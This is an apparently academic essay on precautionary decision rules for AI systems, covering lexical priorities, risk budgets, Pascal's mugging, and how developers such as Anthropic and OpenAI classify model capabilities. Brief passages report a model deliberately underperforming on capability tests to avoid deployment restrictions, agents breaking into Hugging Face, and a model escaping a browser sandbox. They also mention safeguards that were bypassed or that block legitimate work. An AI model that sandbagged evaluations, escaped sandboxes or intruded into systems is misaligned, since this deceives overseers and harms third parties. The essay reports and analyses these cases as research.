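Under a principle called PP(α), an action is ruled out if it is more likely than another to lead to a catastrophe, and two actions are equally acceptable if they are equally likely to do so. This conflicts with covariance, the principle that, other things being equal, an action gets better as a bad outcome gets less likely. Suppose the district can use its north pumps or its south pumps, and each carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. The catastrophe would probably be the loss of the aquifer alone if the district used the north pumps, but the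 loss of both the aquifer and the wetland if it used the south pumps. The two options are equally acceptable under PP(α), but the north pumps are better under covariance. Peterson's proof of the conflict also assumed a complete ranking of actions and a dominance principle, but Stewart shows that PP(α) and covariance are inconsistent without either assumption.

This barely weakens the case for a lexical constraint. A supporter of precaution can drop the part of PP(α) about equal probabilities, and Stewart concedes that some would. The lexical-utility model already omits that part. When the probabilities of catastrophe are equal, the model compares options by u₂, which can be lower if the wetland is lost as well.

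Peterson's other, more serious result uses a weaker principle, PP(δ), which rejects the action more likely to cause a catastrophe only when the two possible catastrophes are equally bad, neither is negligibly unlikely, and the difference in likelihood is large enough. The principle conflicts with what Peterson calls an Archimedean condition, which requires that some non-negligible increase in the likelihood of a catastrophe can be exactly offset by making a good ordinary outcome more likely and a worse one less likely. His proof again assumed dominance and a complete ranking.

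Critics objected to the Archimedean condition. Daniel Steel pointed out that people who can only sort outcomes into rough classes, such as "good" and "catastrophic", cannot say what would exactly offset a risk. Thomas Boyer-Kassem argued that the precautionary principle is meant for deep uncertainty, where even comparing likelihoods may be impossible, and for values that have no common measure. If he is right, Peterson's theorem does not apply to the most important cases.

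In Stewart's version of the result, some events can't be compared in likelihood. The agent can have a set of probability functions, and it treats one event as at least as likely as another only if the first is at least as likely under every function in the set. The agent has a choice function, which picks out the acceptable options from any menu, instead of a ranking of actions. Two options can both be acceptable without being equally good, for example because they can't be compared.

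The Archimedean condition then becomes a claim about a single pair of actions, X and Y, with the same possible outcomes. None of these outcomes is negligibly unlikely, and exactly one is catastrophic. Y is sufficiently more likely than X to lead to the catastrophe, yet Y is acceptable in a choice between the two. PP(δ), restated for choice functions, makes every such Y unacceptable. The two conditions therefore contradict each other, and Stewart proves this without assuming dominance or a complete ranking.

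The proof is short because one condition forbids a certain kind of trade-off in every case and the other requires that it be acceptable in at least one. The theorem shows that no one can consistently hold PP(δ) and allow an occasional exception, even by appealing to deep uncertainty or incomparable values. It doesn't show that the precautionary principle contradicts itself. An agent with strict priority keeps PP(δ) and refuses all exceptions. An agent with a risk limit of 0.001 will accept a risk of 0.0008 over a risk of 0.0002 to get more water, which violates PP(δ) if those risks count as non-negligible and the difference between them as large enough.

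Stewart also describes a rule that puts trade-offs first and precaution second. The agent first keeps only the actions that Good's rule permits, which are those that are best under at least one probability function in its set. It then chooses among them by maximin expected utility. If the probability of H3 could be anything from 0.001 to 0.005, the first step rules out waiting and the system pumps slowly, as it did under Hill's rule. If the range were 0.0005 to 0.0015, fast pumping would be best throughout the range, so precaution would have no influence.

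### Ignoring small differences or small risks

Most supporters of the precautionary principle want it to allow exceptions. In an earlier paper, *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, Stefánsson (2018) argues that this requires one of two provisos. The rule can ignore small differences in the likelihood of catastrophe, as PP(δ) does, or it can ignore any catastrophe whose likelihood is below a threshold. He combines each proviso with a weak version of the Archimedean condition, on which a better chance of ordinary goods can make up for at least some non-negligible increase in the likelihood of catastrophe.

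Ignoring small differences leads to a cycle. Suppose a difference of less than 0.001 is too small to matter, and the district has three plans:

| Plan | Probability of catastrophe | Water supplied |
|---|---:|---|
| X | 0.0020 | Least |
| Y | 0.0027 | More |
| Z | 0.0034 | Most |

Y is better than X because it supplies more water and the extra risk, 0.0007, is too small to matter. Z is better than Y for the same reason. But Z is riskier than X by 0.0014, which is large enough to matter, so X is better than Z. This violates transitivity, the principle that an agent who prefers Z to Y and Y to X should prefer Z to X. The argument's only technical assumption is that the likelihood of a catastrophe can rise far enough to trigger the rule, which a supporter of precaution can hardly deny.

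I think this part of the argument succeeds. Somebody could charge the district a small fee for each move from X to Y to Z and back to X, and the district would pay every time. This cycle is possible because a difference of 0.0007 is too small to count under the proviso, but two such differences together are large enough.

A threshold avoids the cycle, because an action is either above the limit or not. But Stefánsson shows that a threshold violates a different condition, sub-alternative dominance. This condition requires that if two options can be divided into matching parts, and an agent prefers one option on every part, the agent should prefer that option as a whole. For example, someone who prefers living in Boston to living in Miami in every season should prefer to live in Boston all year. The condition applies only when the parts don't interact. A person might prefer a few drinks to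 none on each evening of the year, but still prefer never drinking to drinking every evening, because the effects build up.

Risk limits violate this condition even when the parts don't interact. Take two farm chemicals, each with an independent 0.0006 chance of causing the same ecological disaster. A regulator with a limit of 0.001 would approve either one on its own, but approving both carries a risk of about 0.0012, which is over the limit. Stefánsson concludes that the regulator can't judge chemicals one at a time as farmers request approval. She would have to consider every chemical that anyone will ever want to use, all at once, which is impossible.

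Expected value avoids this problem with the two chemicals. If each one's benefit exceeds its expected harm, their total benefit exceeds their total expected harm, because the combined risk is never more than the sum of the separate risks. A limit fails because each risk can be below it while the combined risk is above it.

But the conclusion about the regulator seems too strong. Like Hill's governor with his bets, she can keep a running total and refuse the second chemical because only 0.0004 of the limit is left. This requires a record of past approvals but no foresight. She would need foresight only to make the best use of the limit, since the second chemical might have been the more valuable one. Stefánsson considers thresholds that vary from case to case and doubts that one that varied enough to escape his result could be practical, coherent and not ad hoc, but a running total is at least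 a serious candidate. He also notes in the later paper that many other choice rules give different answers depending on whether an agent applies them to one decision at a time or to all decisions at once.

### A thousand small risks

An AI system may make far more decisions than a chemicals regulator. With ε = 0.001, a thousand actions that each carry an independent 0.0009 chance of catastrophe all pass the check. The probability of at least one catastrophe is

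1 − (1 − 0.0009)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.59

Moral philosophers reached this problem through absolute prohibitions. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, by Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), describes a skier who is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. Shooting him is the only way to save them, but we don't know whether he is doing it on purpose. *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty, a reply to Jackson and Smith* (2008) explains that someone who holds that killing the innocent is always wrong could let the prohibition depend on whether we are certain enough about his intent.

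Suppose the limit on the chance of killing an innocent person is 5%, and there are two such skiers on separate slopes, each with an independent 4% chance of being innocent. Shooting either one alone is permissible, but shooting both carries a 7.8% chance of killing at least one innocent person, which exceeds the limit. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that theories with lexical priorities risk producing pairs like this, where each action is permissible but the pair is not. The alternatives he describes are no better. If the prohibition applies only when we are certain, it is irrelevant to most decisions, and if it applies to any risk at all, it is absurdly demanding.

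Several philosophers have tried to build a lexical theory that gives sensible answers about risk. Chad Lee-Stronach, in *Moral priorities under risk* (2020), excludes the most improbable outcomes from the decision. Barrington (2022) looks for a theory on which ordinary benefits can justify a small risk of violating a duty but no benefit can justify a large one. This is difficult with a single scale of value, because if some benefit outweighs a small risk, a greater benefit should outweigh a greater risk. Barrington's solution, Filtered Maximization, rules out some acts before comparing the rest, much as a risk limit does.

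The figure of 59% depends on the risks being independent, which they may not be when they come from uncertainty about values. Suppose all thousand actions are catastrophic if a single value hypothesis with a probability of 0.0009 is true, and none is otherwise. The probability that the agent causes a catastrophe is then 0.0009 however many of the actions it takes. To estimate the danger of a long run of permitted actions, a designer needs to know which of them would be catastrophic under the same hypothesis.

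### Risk budgets

The usual remedy is a lifetime risk budget. The agent gets a total, B, and each action uses up an amount equal to its probability of catastrophe. Once the budget runs out, the agent may take only actions that carry no risk. The probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities, even if they are not independent, so the probability of catastrophe over the agent's lifetime cannot exceed B. With B = 0.01, the agent can take eleven actions with a risk of 0.0009 each and must refuse the twelfth.

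Adding up the probabilities is safe but can use up far more of the risk budget than necessary. For the thousand actions that are unsafe under one hypothesis, the sum is 0.9, a thousand times the real risk. The agent can avoid this by counting each hypothesis against the budget only once, but then it has to track which hypotheses each risk comes from as well as its size.

The order of decisions also matters. An agent that uses up its risk budget on small conveniences in the first month has none left when a dam is about to fail and the only remedy is slightly risky. Dividing the budget in advance would prevent this, but splitting a budget of 0.01 equally among a thousand decisions allows only 0.00001 for each, and the agent may not know whether it will make a thousand decisions or a million. Even waiting usually carries some risk, so an agent that has used up its budget may have no permitted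 action.

Someone also has to decide whether the budget applies to each copy of the system or to all copies together. If a company runs a thousand copies and each uses its full budget of 0.01, the expected number of catastrophes is about ten. A company that wants to limit the total must share one budget among the copies.

A more philosophical difficulty is that the budget makes the agent's choices depend on dangers that have passed. Suppose two agents are in identical situations, except that one has already taken eleven risky actions without disaster and the other has taken none. The budget stops the experienced agent but lets the new one act. An agent that cared only about the future would see no reason for this difference and would give itself a new budget. If it did this whenever its budget ran out, it would eventually take all thousand actions.

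The designer has a good answer to this. She sets the limit before the agent is deployed, not at its twelfth decision, and a limit on the total risk makes sense when all the risks lie ahead. But the agent must then follow a plan that it might not pick if it chose again halfway through.

### Lexical ordering in learning systems

Joar Skalse and colleagues built lexical ordering into reinforcement learning in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their agents have a list of reward functions in order of priority, instead of a single function. In one family of their methods, the agent learns a separate estimate of long-run reward for each function. It keeps the actions that come within a small tolerance of the best on the first function, then compares those on the second, and so on down the list. Skalse and colleagues proved that their methods converge to lexicographically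 optimal behaviour, and compared them with other constrained learning methods for imposing safety constraints.

Learned estimates are almost never exactly equal, so without the tolerance the first function would decide nearly every choice. Strict priority had this problem with H4 and H5, and a tolerance handles it well. If the first function is the probability of avoiding catastrophe and the tolerance is 0.001, the aquifer system keeps both slow pumping and waiting as options, even if H4 is twice as probable as H5. It then chooses slow pumping because that supplies more water.

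A system with a tolerance also ignores small differences, so the trouble with plans X, Y and Z returns. Offered all three, a system with a tolerance of 0.001 keeps X and Y, which are within 0.001 of the safest, and picks Y because it supplies more water. If X becomes unavailable, Y and Z are both within the tolerance, so the system switches to Z, which is riskier, even though it wasn't going to choose X. This violates a principle Stewart discusses, property α, which requires an acceptable option to remain acceptable when other options are removed. The losses can also accumulate, since an agent that may give up 0.001 of safety at each step can give up much more over a thousand steps.

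In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi designs a corrigible agent, meaning one that lets people correct it or switch it off. The agent has five separate utility functions, in order of priority: deferring to humans, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having a low impact, and doing its task. It adds them together with weights large enough that each utility outranks all those below it. Nayebi proves that the agent is corrigible in a one-round game in which a human may want to switch it off, and extends the guarantee to agents that act over many steps and create other agents. Nayebi also proves an upper bound on the probability of a safety violation when the agent learns its utilities with some error and plans imperfectly. The paper includes a proof that no general procedure can decide whether an agent modified by an attacker will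 ever become unsafe.

When safety is a matter of probability, a weighted sum does not give it strict lexical priority. Suppose ordinary worth in the aquifer example runs from 0 to 10, and a catastrophe subtracts 10,000. Ordinary worth can then outweigh a difference in the probability of catastrophe only if that difference is below 10 ÷ 10,000 = 0.001. H3 lowers the score of fast pumping by 30 points, which is more than the extra water could add. H4 lowers the score of slow pumping by 0.00001 points, which is too little to affect the decision. The weighted sum satisfies continuity and transitivity, and it protects the aquifer without halting pumping because of a one-in-a-billion hypothesis.

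It does this by fixing in advance how much every catastrophe counts and by capping the value of ordinary goods. If fast pumping could save a harvest worth 500, then with the same weight the task would outweigh any difference below 0.05, and H3 would no longer be enough to stop it. The designer would have to raise the weight to 500,000 to restore the old limit, so she needs to know beforehand the most the task could be worth.

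## Precaution as a tiebreak and as a default classification

A precautionary tiebreak needs no such weight. A lexical constraint puts severity first, whereas under a tiebreak the agent considers severity only when its other considerations are balanced. Even a tiny difference in those other considerations settles the choice, so the designer never has to say how much a catastrophe counts or how much the task could be worth.

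### Ties between hypotheses and ties between actions

A tie can arise when the system chooses hypotheses for the worst-case set or, later, when it chooses an action. Suppose it has time to evaluate only two hypotheses, and H1 takes one place in the set. If H2 and H3 were equally probable, a tiebreak would give the other place to H3, which predicts more harm. But H2 is about 32 times as probable as H3 (0.097 versus 0.003), so the tiebreak doesn't apply. The set contains H1 and H2, and the system pumps fast.

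The actions don't tie either, since the worst case over those two hypotheses is 7 for fast pumping and 6 for slow pumping. If slow pumping were worth 7 under H2, the two would tie, and a tiebreak could favour the safer one. But neither hypothesis in the set treats fast pumping as harmful, so the system would have to use a hypothesis it had left out, such as H3, to identify the safer action. That would save the aquifer only because the two values happened to be equal, and if slow pumping were worth 6.99, the system would pump fast again.

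Maximin produces ties between actions more often than averaging does, because it uses only one number for each action, its worst-case worth. Suppose the set also contains a hypothesis under which a drought ruins the district whatever the system does, so every action has a worth of −50. All three actions then have the same worst case, and the tiebreak alone determines the choice. Consulting H3 to break the tie rules out fast pumping but leaves slow pumping tied with waiting, so the designer needs a further rule, such as picking the action with the higher average.

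### When nearly equal counts as equal

Exact ties between probabilities are as rare as exact ties between learned estimates, so a designer might count two hypotheses as tied if neither is more than twice as probable as the other. This seems reasonable, since few people could defend a distinction between probabilities of 0.003 and 0.005.

The trouble is that near-ties form chains. Suppose the last place in the set belongs to a hypothesis with a probability of 0.05. A more alarming hypothesis has a probability of 0.025, so the two are tied and the more alarming one takes the place. It then ties with a still more alarming one at 0.0125, and so on. The number of halvings between 0.05 and one in a billion is

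log₂(0.05 ÷ 10⁻⁹) = log₂(50,000,000) ≈ 25.6

After 26 ties, the place goes to a hypothesis with a probability below one in a billion. The original hypothesis is more than fifty million times as probable and would easily have won a direct comparison. The pumping plans X, Y and Z failed in the same way.

Someone who wants to block an action can build such a chain by starting with a plausible worry and adding details that are each about as likely as not and make the disaster worse. Treating hypotheses as tied only when their probabilities are within 10% of each other doesn't help much, because it just lengthens the chain from 26 links to 186.

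The remedy is to compare every hypothesis with one fixed reference, such as the 0.01 cutoff, rather than with whichever hypothesis currently holds the place. If probabilities within a factor of two count as tied, an alarming hypothesis ties with the cutoff when its probability is at least 0.005, and a chain of ties cannot lower this limit. But the system then has two cutoffs, 0.01 for ordinary hypotheses and 0.005 for alarming ones, which amounts to a stakes-scaled threshold with a single step. H3 still fails at 0.003. A factor of four would admit it, but a designer who picks four for that reason has to justify the number by the size of the harm and the burden of precaution, and the tiebreak was supposed to make that judgement unnecessary.

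### Dangerous until ruled out

A burden-of-proof default is stronger than a tiebreak. The agent treats the dangerous hypothesis as true until the evidence rules it out:

keep H in the set unless P(H) < r

where r is the probability at which the agent counts H as ruled out. A tiebreak needs the two sides to be balanced, whereas a default also applies when the danger is fairly unlikely but nobody has excluded it. With r = 0.001, H3 enters the set at 0.003. It will stay there as long as H2 remains a serious possibility, because the farmers' ratings can't separate the two. A default is therefore cheap when a decisive test is on the way and expensive when no test can settle the question.

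Companies that develop advanced AI models apply defaults like this to their own products. Their hypotheses are about what a model can do, which is a question of fact, not value. The companies also choose a short list of dangers in advance, so an outsider can't trigger the default by inventing a new danger.

### What the developers could not rule out

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes this default. It requires stronger protections if a model reaches a capability threshold, or if the company has "not yet determined" that the model is far enough below it. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 standard, which aims to stop people from using a model to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and to stop sophisticated criminals from stealing the model. Anthropic hadn't determined whether Opus 4 needed this standard. It had decided that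 the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not, and it had ruled out that Opus 4 needed a stricter one, so the default moved Opus 4 up only one level.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) says the company began preparing because it thought its upcoming models were increasingly likely to meet the threshold. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that has reached ASL-3 differs from one that Anthropic treats as if it had. Both get the same protections, but Anthropic's promises about what it will do once a model reaches a level may not apply to a model it only treats as having reached it.

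OpenAI has a similar policy, the Preparedness Framework, with levels that include High and Critical. In July 2025 it classed ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run software, as High in biology and chemistry, the level for models that could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI concedes in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) that it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this.

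The agent's test results were mixed. It correctly answered four of ten very hard biology questions that required a literature search, while an earlier model, o3, averaged 1.5. It scored below the median expert at correcting faulty laboratory protocols. Seven outside experts thought it could greatly help people with some laboratory experience, but they found errors that could set those people back by months.

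OpenAI's reasoning was more explicit in February 2026, when it classed GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes software, as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes three tests: hacking puzzles, attacks on web applications, and longer attacks on simulated networks. OpenAI considers strong results on all three necessary but not sufficient for the High level. Earlier models had fallen short on at least one. GPT-5.3-Codex met the standard on all three, and it solved 80% of the network scenarios, compared with 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI could therefore no longer rule out High.

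A necessary condition works well as a test for ruling something out. If every High model passes, a failure lowers the probability of High to zero, while a pass may raise it only a little. Suppose OpenAI had started with a probability of 0.2, and half of all models below High would also pass. Then

P(High | pass) = 0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.33

The model is still probably not High, but the default classes it as High. There was also evidence against classing GPT-5.3-Codex as High, since it solved none of the security company Irregular's challenges in planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

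This reasoning holds only if failing a test shows that the model lacks the ability. In the ChatGPT agent card, OpenAI warns that its test results are lower bounds, because better prompts or tools might reveal more capability. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that GPT-5.3-Codex sometimes deliberately underperformed on questions about subjects such as biology, and in some cases reasoned about avoiding restrictions on its deployment. A failed test is much weaker evidence of inability if the model may have failed on purpose.

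On 7 August 2026, OpenAI applied the same reasoning one level higher, to an unreleased model, Astra. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on such a system when given a general goal. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra met this definition. It had expert opinions and preliminary results from the previous few days, but had not finished its assessment.

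### What the precautions cost

For Opus 4, Anthropic added programs that scan requests and answers for dangerous weapons information. It described the extra computing as moderate and accepted that the programs would sometimes block legitimate questions. It also added more than a hundred security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems, which would slow a thief because the file they would have to copy is very large.

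OpenAI's safeguards for ChatGPT agent included refusing prompts that might be meant to help someone make a bioweapon and flagging suspicious requests for expert review. An OpenAI employee quoted in Fortune (2025) couldn't say for sure that the model was dangerous but thought releasing it without comprehensive mitigations would have been "deeply irresponsible."

When OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, it held back full access for other companies' software, as Fortune (2026) reported. It also asked people who often used the riskier functions to prove their identity, and sent some suspicious requests to a weaker model. On a deliberately difficult test set, only 37.1% of the prompts and 24.1% of the answers that its monitor flagged were truly high-risk. The monitor also missed about 22% of the high-risk prompts. Ordinary traffic contains fewer borderline cases, and OpenAI predicts on its *Cyber Safety*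 page that the measures will affect a very small portion of it. The UK's AI Security Institute found a general method of getting past the safeguards in about ten hours.

Precaution was more burdensome for Astra. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company delayed parts of the model's development and release, limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers, and expected its monitors to interrupt some legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. The default classification caused only part of the delay. OpenAI had also paused some training for two weeks because its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

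Later changes at Anthropic suggest how much harmless work a cautious rule can block. In August 2026 the company cut the biology blocks on its Claude Fable 5 model by about 85% to reduce false alarms (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In November it released Fable 5.2, which still blocks most biology research tasks. Anthropic counted about 55% fewer blocks overall than with Fable 5.1 and considers the safeguards just as robust (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026), which would mean that more than half of the earlier blocks added no protection.

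### What later evidence showed

Only the Astra precaution has clear support from later evidence. OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level, 25 days after saying that it couldn't rule this out. In one test the model found and exploited two previously unknown flaws. In another it broke out of a well-defended browser and ran commands on the host computer. The default classification had brought in stricter controls before most of this evidence was available.

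The evidence on whether GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High threshold is indirect. When OpenAI classed the previous model, GPT-5.2-Codex, as below High, it predicted that its models would soon reach that level. It later assessed GPT-5.6 Sol as High, and Fortune (2026) names Sol as one of the models involved in the Hugging Face breach. These events suggest that GPT-5.3-Codex was close to the threshold, but they don't show whether it reached it.

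The two biological cases are still unresolved. In August 2025 OpenAI classed GPT-5 as High in biology and again said that it lacked definitive evidence, so it applied the precaution to a new model before anyone had confirmed that the old one needed it. In September 2026 Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who were using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. That is evidence that the threat is real, but not that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold in May 2025.

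One of the four classifications has been confirmed as justified and three are still open, so the justified share could be anything from a quarter to all of them. Even if we knew the exact share, we couldn't judge the default by it. When the harm far exceeds the cost of precaution, the cost-ratio threshold is so low that precautions taken under a good default would usually turn out to be unnecessary. A fair test would also need to include models that developers cleared and that later proved dangerous. These four cases include none, because they were all chosen for having had the precaution applied. They also don't show how much harm the safeguards prevented.

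The companies also report on themselves. NTI's *Risky Business* praises OpenAI for classing ChatGPT agent as High without definitive evidence, while the blog post *ChatGPT Agent* objects that the framework's security standard is too vague for outsiders to disprove a claim to have met it. Announcing a precaution also doesn't guarantee that it operates everywhere. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the filters were off for those exchanges for 11 months. The company's own risk report revealed this, which is a point in favour of such reports, but it took most of a year.

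### Small steps between models

The problem of chained near-ties also arises in these classifications. If a developer compares each model only with the one before it, every increase in capability may look too small to matter, and no model triggers the stronger protections. OpenAI gave this as a reason for classifying ChatGPT agent as High. Its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and it believed a series of minor improvements could take a model past it.

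The remedy is again a fixed reference, and developers don't always provide one. In November 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not reached the company's higher biology threshold, CB-2. Graders estimated that the work expert teams did with Mythos would take 15 working days to reproduce without it. The figure for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear what higher number would have changed it. A developer can also change the reference. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists an updated threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons among the changes to its policy.

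At the end of November, both companies proposed applying the burden of proof earlier, before anyone trains a more powerful model. OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards first, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Its initial threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. For common benchmarks, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text, alongside other tests. However, how well a model predicts text is only loosely related to how dangerous it is.

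Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments before training and said regulators should be able to block training if they find the risks unacceptable. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei said no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the delay. He considered six weeks a substantial sacrifice in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. OpenAI made a similar point about its own pause in September and argued that common standards would let developers be cautious without falling behind rivals.

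## Invented catastrophes and the limits on what may enter

AI developers choose in advance which dangers they have to rule out. An agent that considers every hypothesis it hears has no such list, and under the product rule a large enough claimed loss will get a hypothesis into its worst-case set. H4 has a probability of one in a billion, but its inventor claimed a loss of 10¹², so its product is 1000, compared with 3 for H3.

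If H4 is the only invented hypothesis, the product rule admits it alongside H3 and the system waits instead of pumping. Maximising expected value doesn't help, because H4 lowers the expected value of slow pumping from 7.80 to about −992. The best option is then fast pumping, at 6.68, which ruins the aquifer if H3 is true.

### Pascal's mugging

This weakness of expected value has been known since *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), in which a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers from outside our world to simulate and kill 3^^^^3 people if he doesn't get it. In this notation, 3^^3 is about 7.6 trillion, 3^^^3 is a tower of exponents made of that many threes, and 3^^^^3 is far larger again. The listener thinks the stranger is almost certainly lying, but multiplying 3^^^^3 by any ordinary small probability, even one with millions of zeros after the decimal point,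 still leaves practically 3^^^^3.

A prior that halves with each extra bit of description, like the one Bengio suggested, gives such an extravagant story a smaller probability. Yudkowsky points out that this isn't enough, because a short program can compute a huge number. Suppose H4's inventor uses 40 more bits of description to raise the loss from 10¹² to 10 raised to the power 10¹². The prior falls by a factor of about a trillion, while the loss gains almost a trillion zeros.

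*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) retold the story with smaller numbers and a promise in place of a threat. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks for Pascal's wallet, which Pascal values at one happy day. In return, the mugger promises to use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra happy days. Pascal puts the probability that the mugger can and will do this at one in 10 quadrillion. The expected gain is 100 happy days, against the one he would lose, so Pascal hands over the wallet. Every quantity in the story is finite, so doubts about the mathematics of infinity give him no reason to refuse.

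In a reply to Bostrom, Baumann (2009) points out that Pascal states his probability that the mugger will keep his promise, whatever it is, before the mugger says what he is promising. The mugger can then always pick a number large enough to win. H4's inventor has the same advantage if she knows the system's probability for her claim and the value of k. At one in a billion and k = 1, she needs to claim a loss of 10⁹, and if the system becomes a thousand times more sceptical, she adds three zeros. A designer can remove part of this advantage by having the system judge the probability of the whole claim, including the size of the loss.

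A person would probably laugh at the mugger, but Yudkowsky worried about an AI that follows its programmed calculations and has no separate sense that the answer is absurd. He suspected that he resisted the mugger because he was unwilling to be exploited by arguments "anyone could make", but he couldn't turn this into a formal rule and left the problem open.

### De Blanc's theorem

The agent can run into this problem without a mugger. The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, considers an agent that has tried a finite number of actions, knows their results, and gives some probability to every computable hypothesis that fits them. He assumes that a program can calculate a positive lower bound for each of these probabilities, such as 2⁻ⁿ for the nth program on a list. He also assumes that outcomes can be good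 or bad without limit, and that a program can find ever more extreme ones.

The proof uses a function that grows faster than any program can follow. Let B(x) be the largest output that any of the first x programs gives for an action nobody has tried. Whatever computable function we compare it with, B is larger infinitely often. For each program, de Blanc constructs a hypothesis that fits everything the agent has seen and gives the untried action a worth at least as large, ignoring its sign, as the program's output. Dividing 1 by the lower bound on a hypothesis's probability gives a number that a program can compute, so B overtakes that number infinitely often too. Each time it does, there is a hypothesis for which

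P(H) × |V_H(a)| ≥ 1

The expected value of the action is a sum that contains infinitely many terms of at least this size, so it doesn't converge.

A later paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), extends the result to an agent that acts repeatedly. If a program can find losses of any size, the expected value of every policy is either minus infinity or undefined.

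For losses, the inequality is the product rule with k = 1. An ideal agent of this kind would therefore admit infinitely many hypotheses against every policy. The probabilities of these hypotheses can't add up to more than 1, so they must shrink towards zero, and the losses must grow without limit to keep the products above 1. No policy then has a lowest value for maximin to compare. Raising k makes no difference, because it is equivalent to measuring losses in a larger unit. More evidence doesn't help either. The hypotheses in the proof predicted all the data with certainty, so Bayes' rule never lowers their probabilities.

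A real system considers only a finite number of hypotheses, so it would always get an answer, but that answer could depend on which enormous loss it happened to include. De Blanc suggests that the agent could consider fewer environments, have a utility function that no program can compute, or have one that depends on something other than its own perceptions. His proof assumes that utility depends only on perceptions, which he calls perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in the paper. He says the simplest remedy may be to bound utility.

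### Capping the severity score

A cap on severity scores is easy to add to the product rule. With a cap of 10⁶, H4's product falls to 10⁻⁹ × 10⁶ = 0.001 and the system leaves it out, while H3's product stays at 3. The inventor gains nothing by claiming a severity above the cap. For an agent that maximises expected value, the designer would cap the losses themselves, and H4 would then lower the value of slow pumping by only 0.001.

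The cap also sets a minimum probability. With a cap of C, no hypothesis with a probability below k/C can pass the product rule, and here that is one in a million. Any cap between about 333 and a billion would keep H3 and exclude H4, so the designer has plenty of room. (Equal-range normalisation also limits H4, but it shrinks H3's severity as well.)

A cap on losses can make a system choose the worse plan, because it treats all harms above the cap as equal. Suppose the cap is a million, and one plan has a 0.002 chance of losing a million while another has a 0.001 chance of losing a billion. Without the cap, the expected losses are 2,000 and a million. With it, they are 2,000 and 1,000, so the system picks the second plan, even though its possible loss is a thousand times larger.

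Decision theorists disagree about whether rationality requires bounded utilities or whether bounds are just a convenient fix. According to *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025), many have concluded that unbounded utilities are irrational, while others keep them and stop assigning numerical expected values to the troublesome gambles. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* reports the economist Robert Aumann's argument that, without bounds, for any chance above zero, some prize would be good enough to make a gamble on it at those odds better than a long and happy life.

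Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, are especially sceptical about a lower bound on value, since extra years of a bad life don't seem to get less bad as they add up. This is a strong objection to a bound in a theory of value, but a weaker one to a cap in an operating rule, because the designer can accept that the system will compare the largest harms badly and leave those decisions to people.

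Some models produce useful results only with a bound. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) studies a population of programs whose fitness settles near the highest attainable level. Even then, a small chance of one catastrophic program could send expected utility to minus infinity. A theorem in the paper rules this out if the average utility at each level of fitness is bounded and varies continuously.

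### Making large claims less credible

A designer could leave the harms alone and lower the probability of any hypothesis that claims a large one. Suppose the system divides each hypothesis's probability by its severity score. H4's probability drops to 10⁻²¹ and its product to one in a billion. H3's probability drops to 0.000003 and its product to 0.003, so H3 goes out as well. The severity cancels,

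[P(H) ÷ s(H)] × s(H) = P(H)

and the product rule turns back into a probability cutoff.

A milder penalty could apply only to severity scores above a million. The system would leave H3's probability as it is and multiply H4's by 10⁶ ÷ 10¹², giving 10⁻¹⁵. The product is then 0.001, the same as under the cap. The two methods give the same product for every hypothesis, but the penalty changes the probability estimate instead of limiting the weight given to a harm, so the designer needs a reason to think the new estimate is accurate.

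Wikipedia's article *Pascal's mugging* describes one such reason, which it traces to a comment by the economist Robin Hanson. If one person can decide the fate of an enormous number of others, very few people can be in that position. Anyone who seems to be in it should therefore suspect a mistake, and suspect it more strongly the more people are supposedly affected. Philosophers call this a leverage penalty. Yudkowsky objected that it also penalises hypotheses that deserve attention. The operator of a dam above a large city really can decide the fate of many people, and she shouldn't need extraordinary evidence to believe it.

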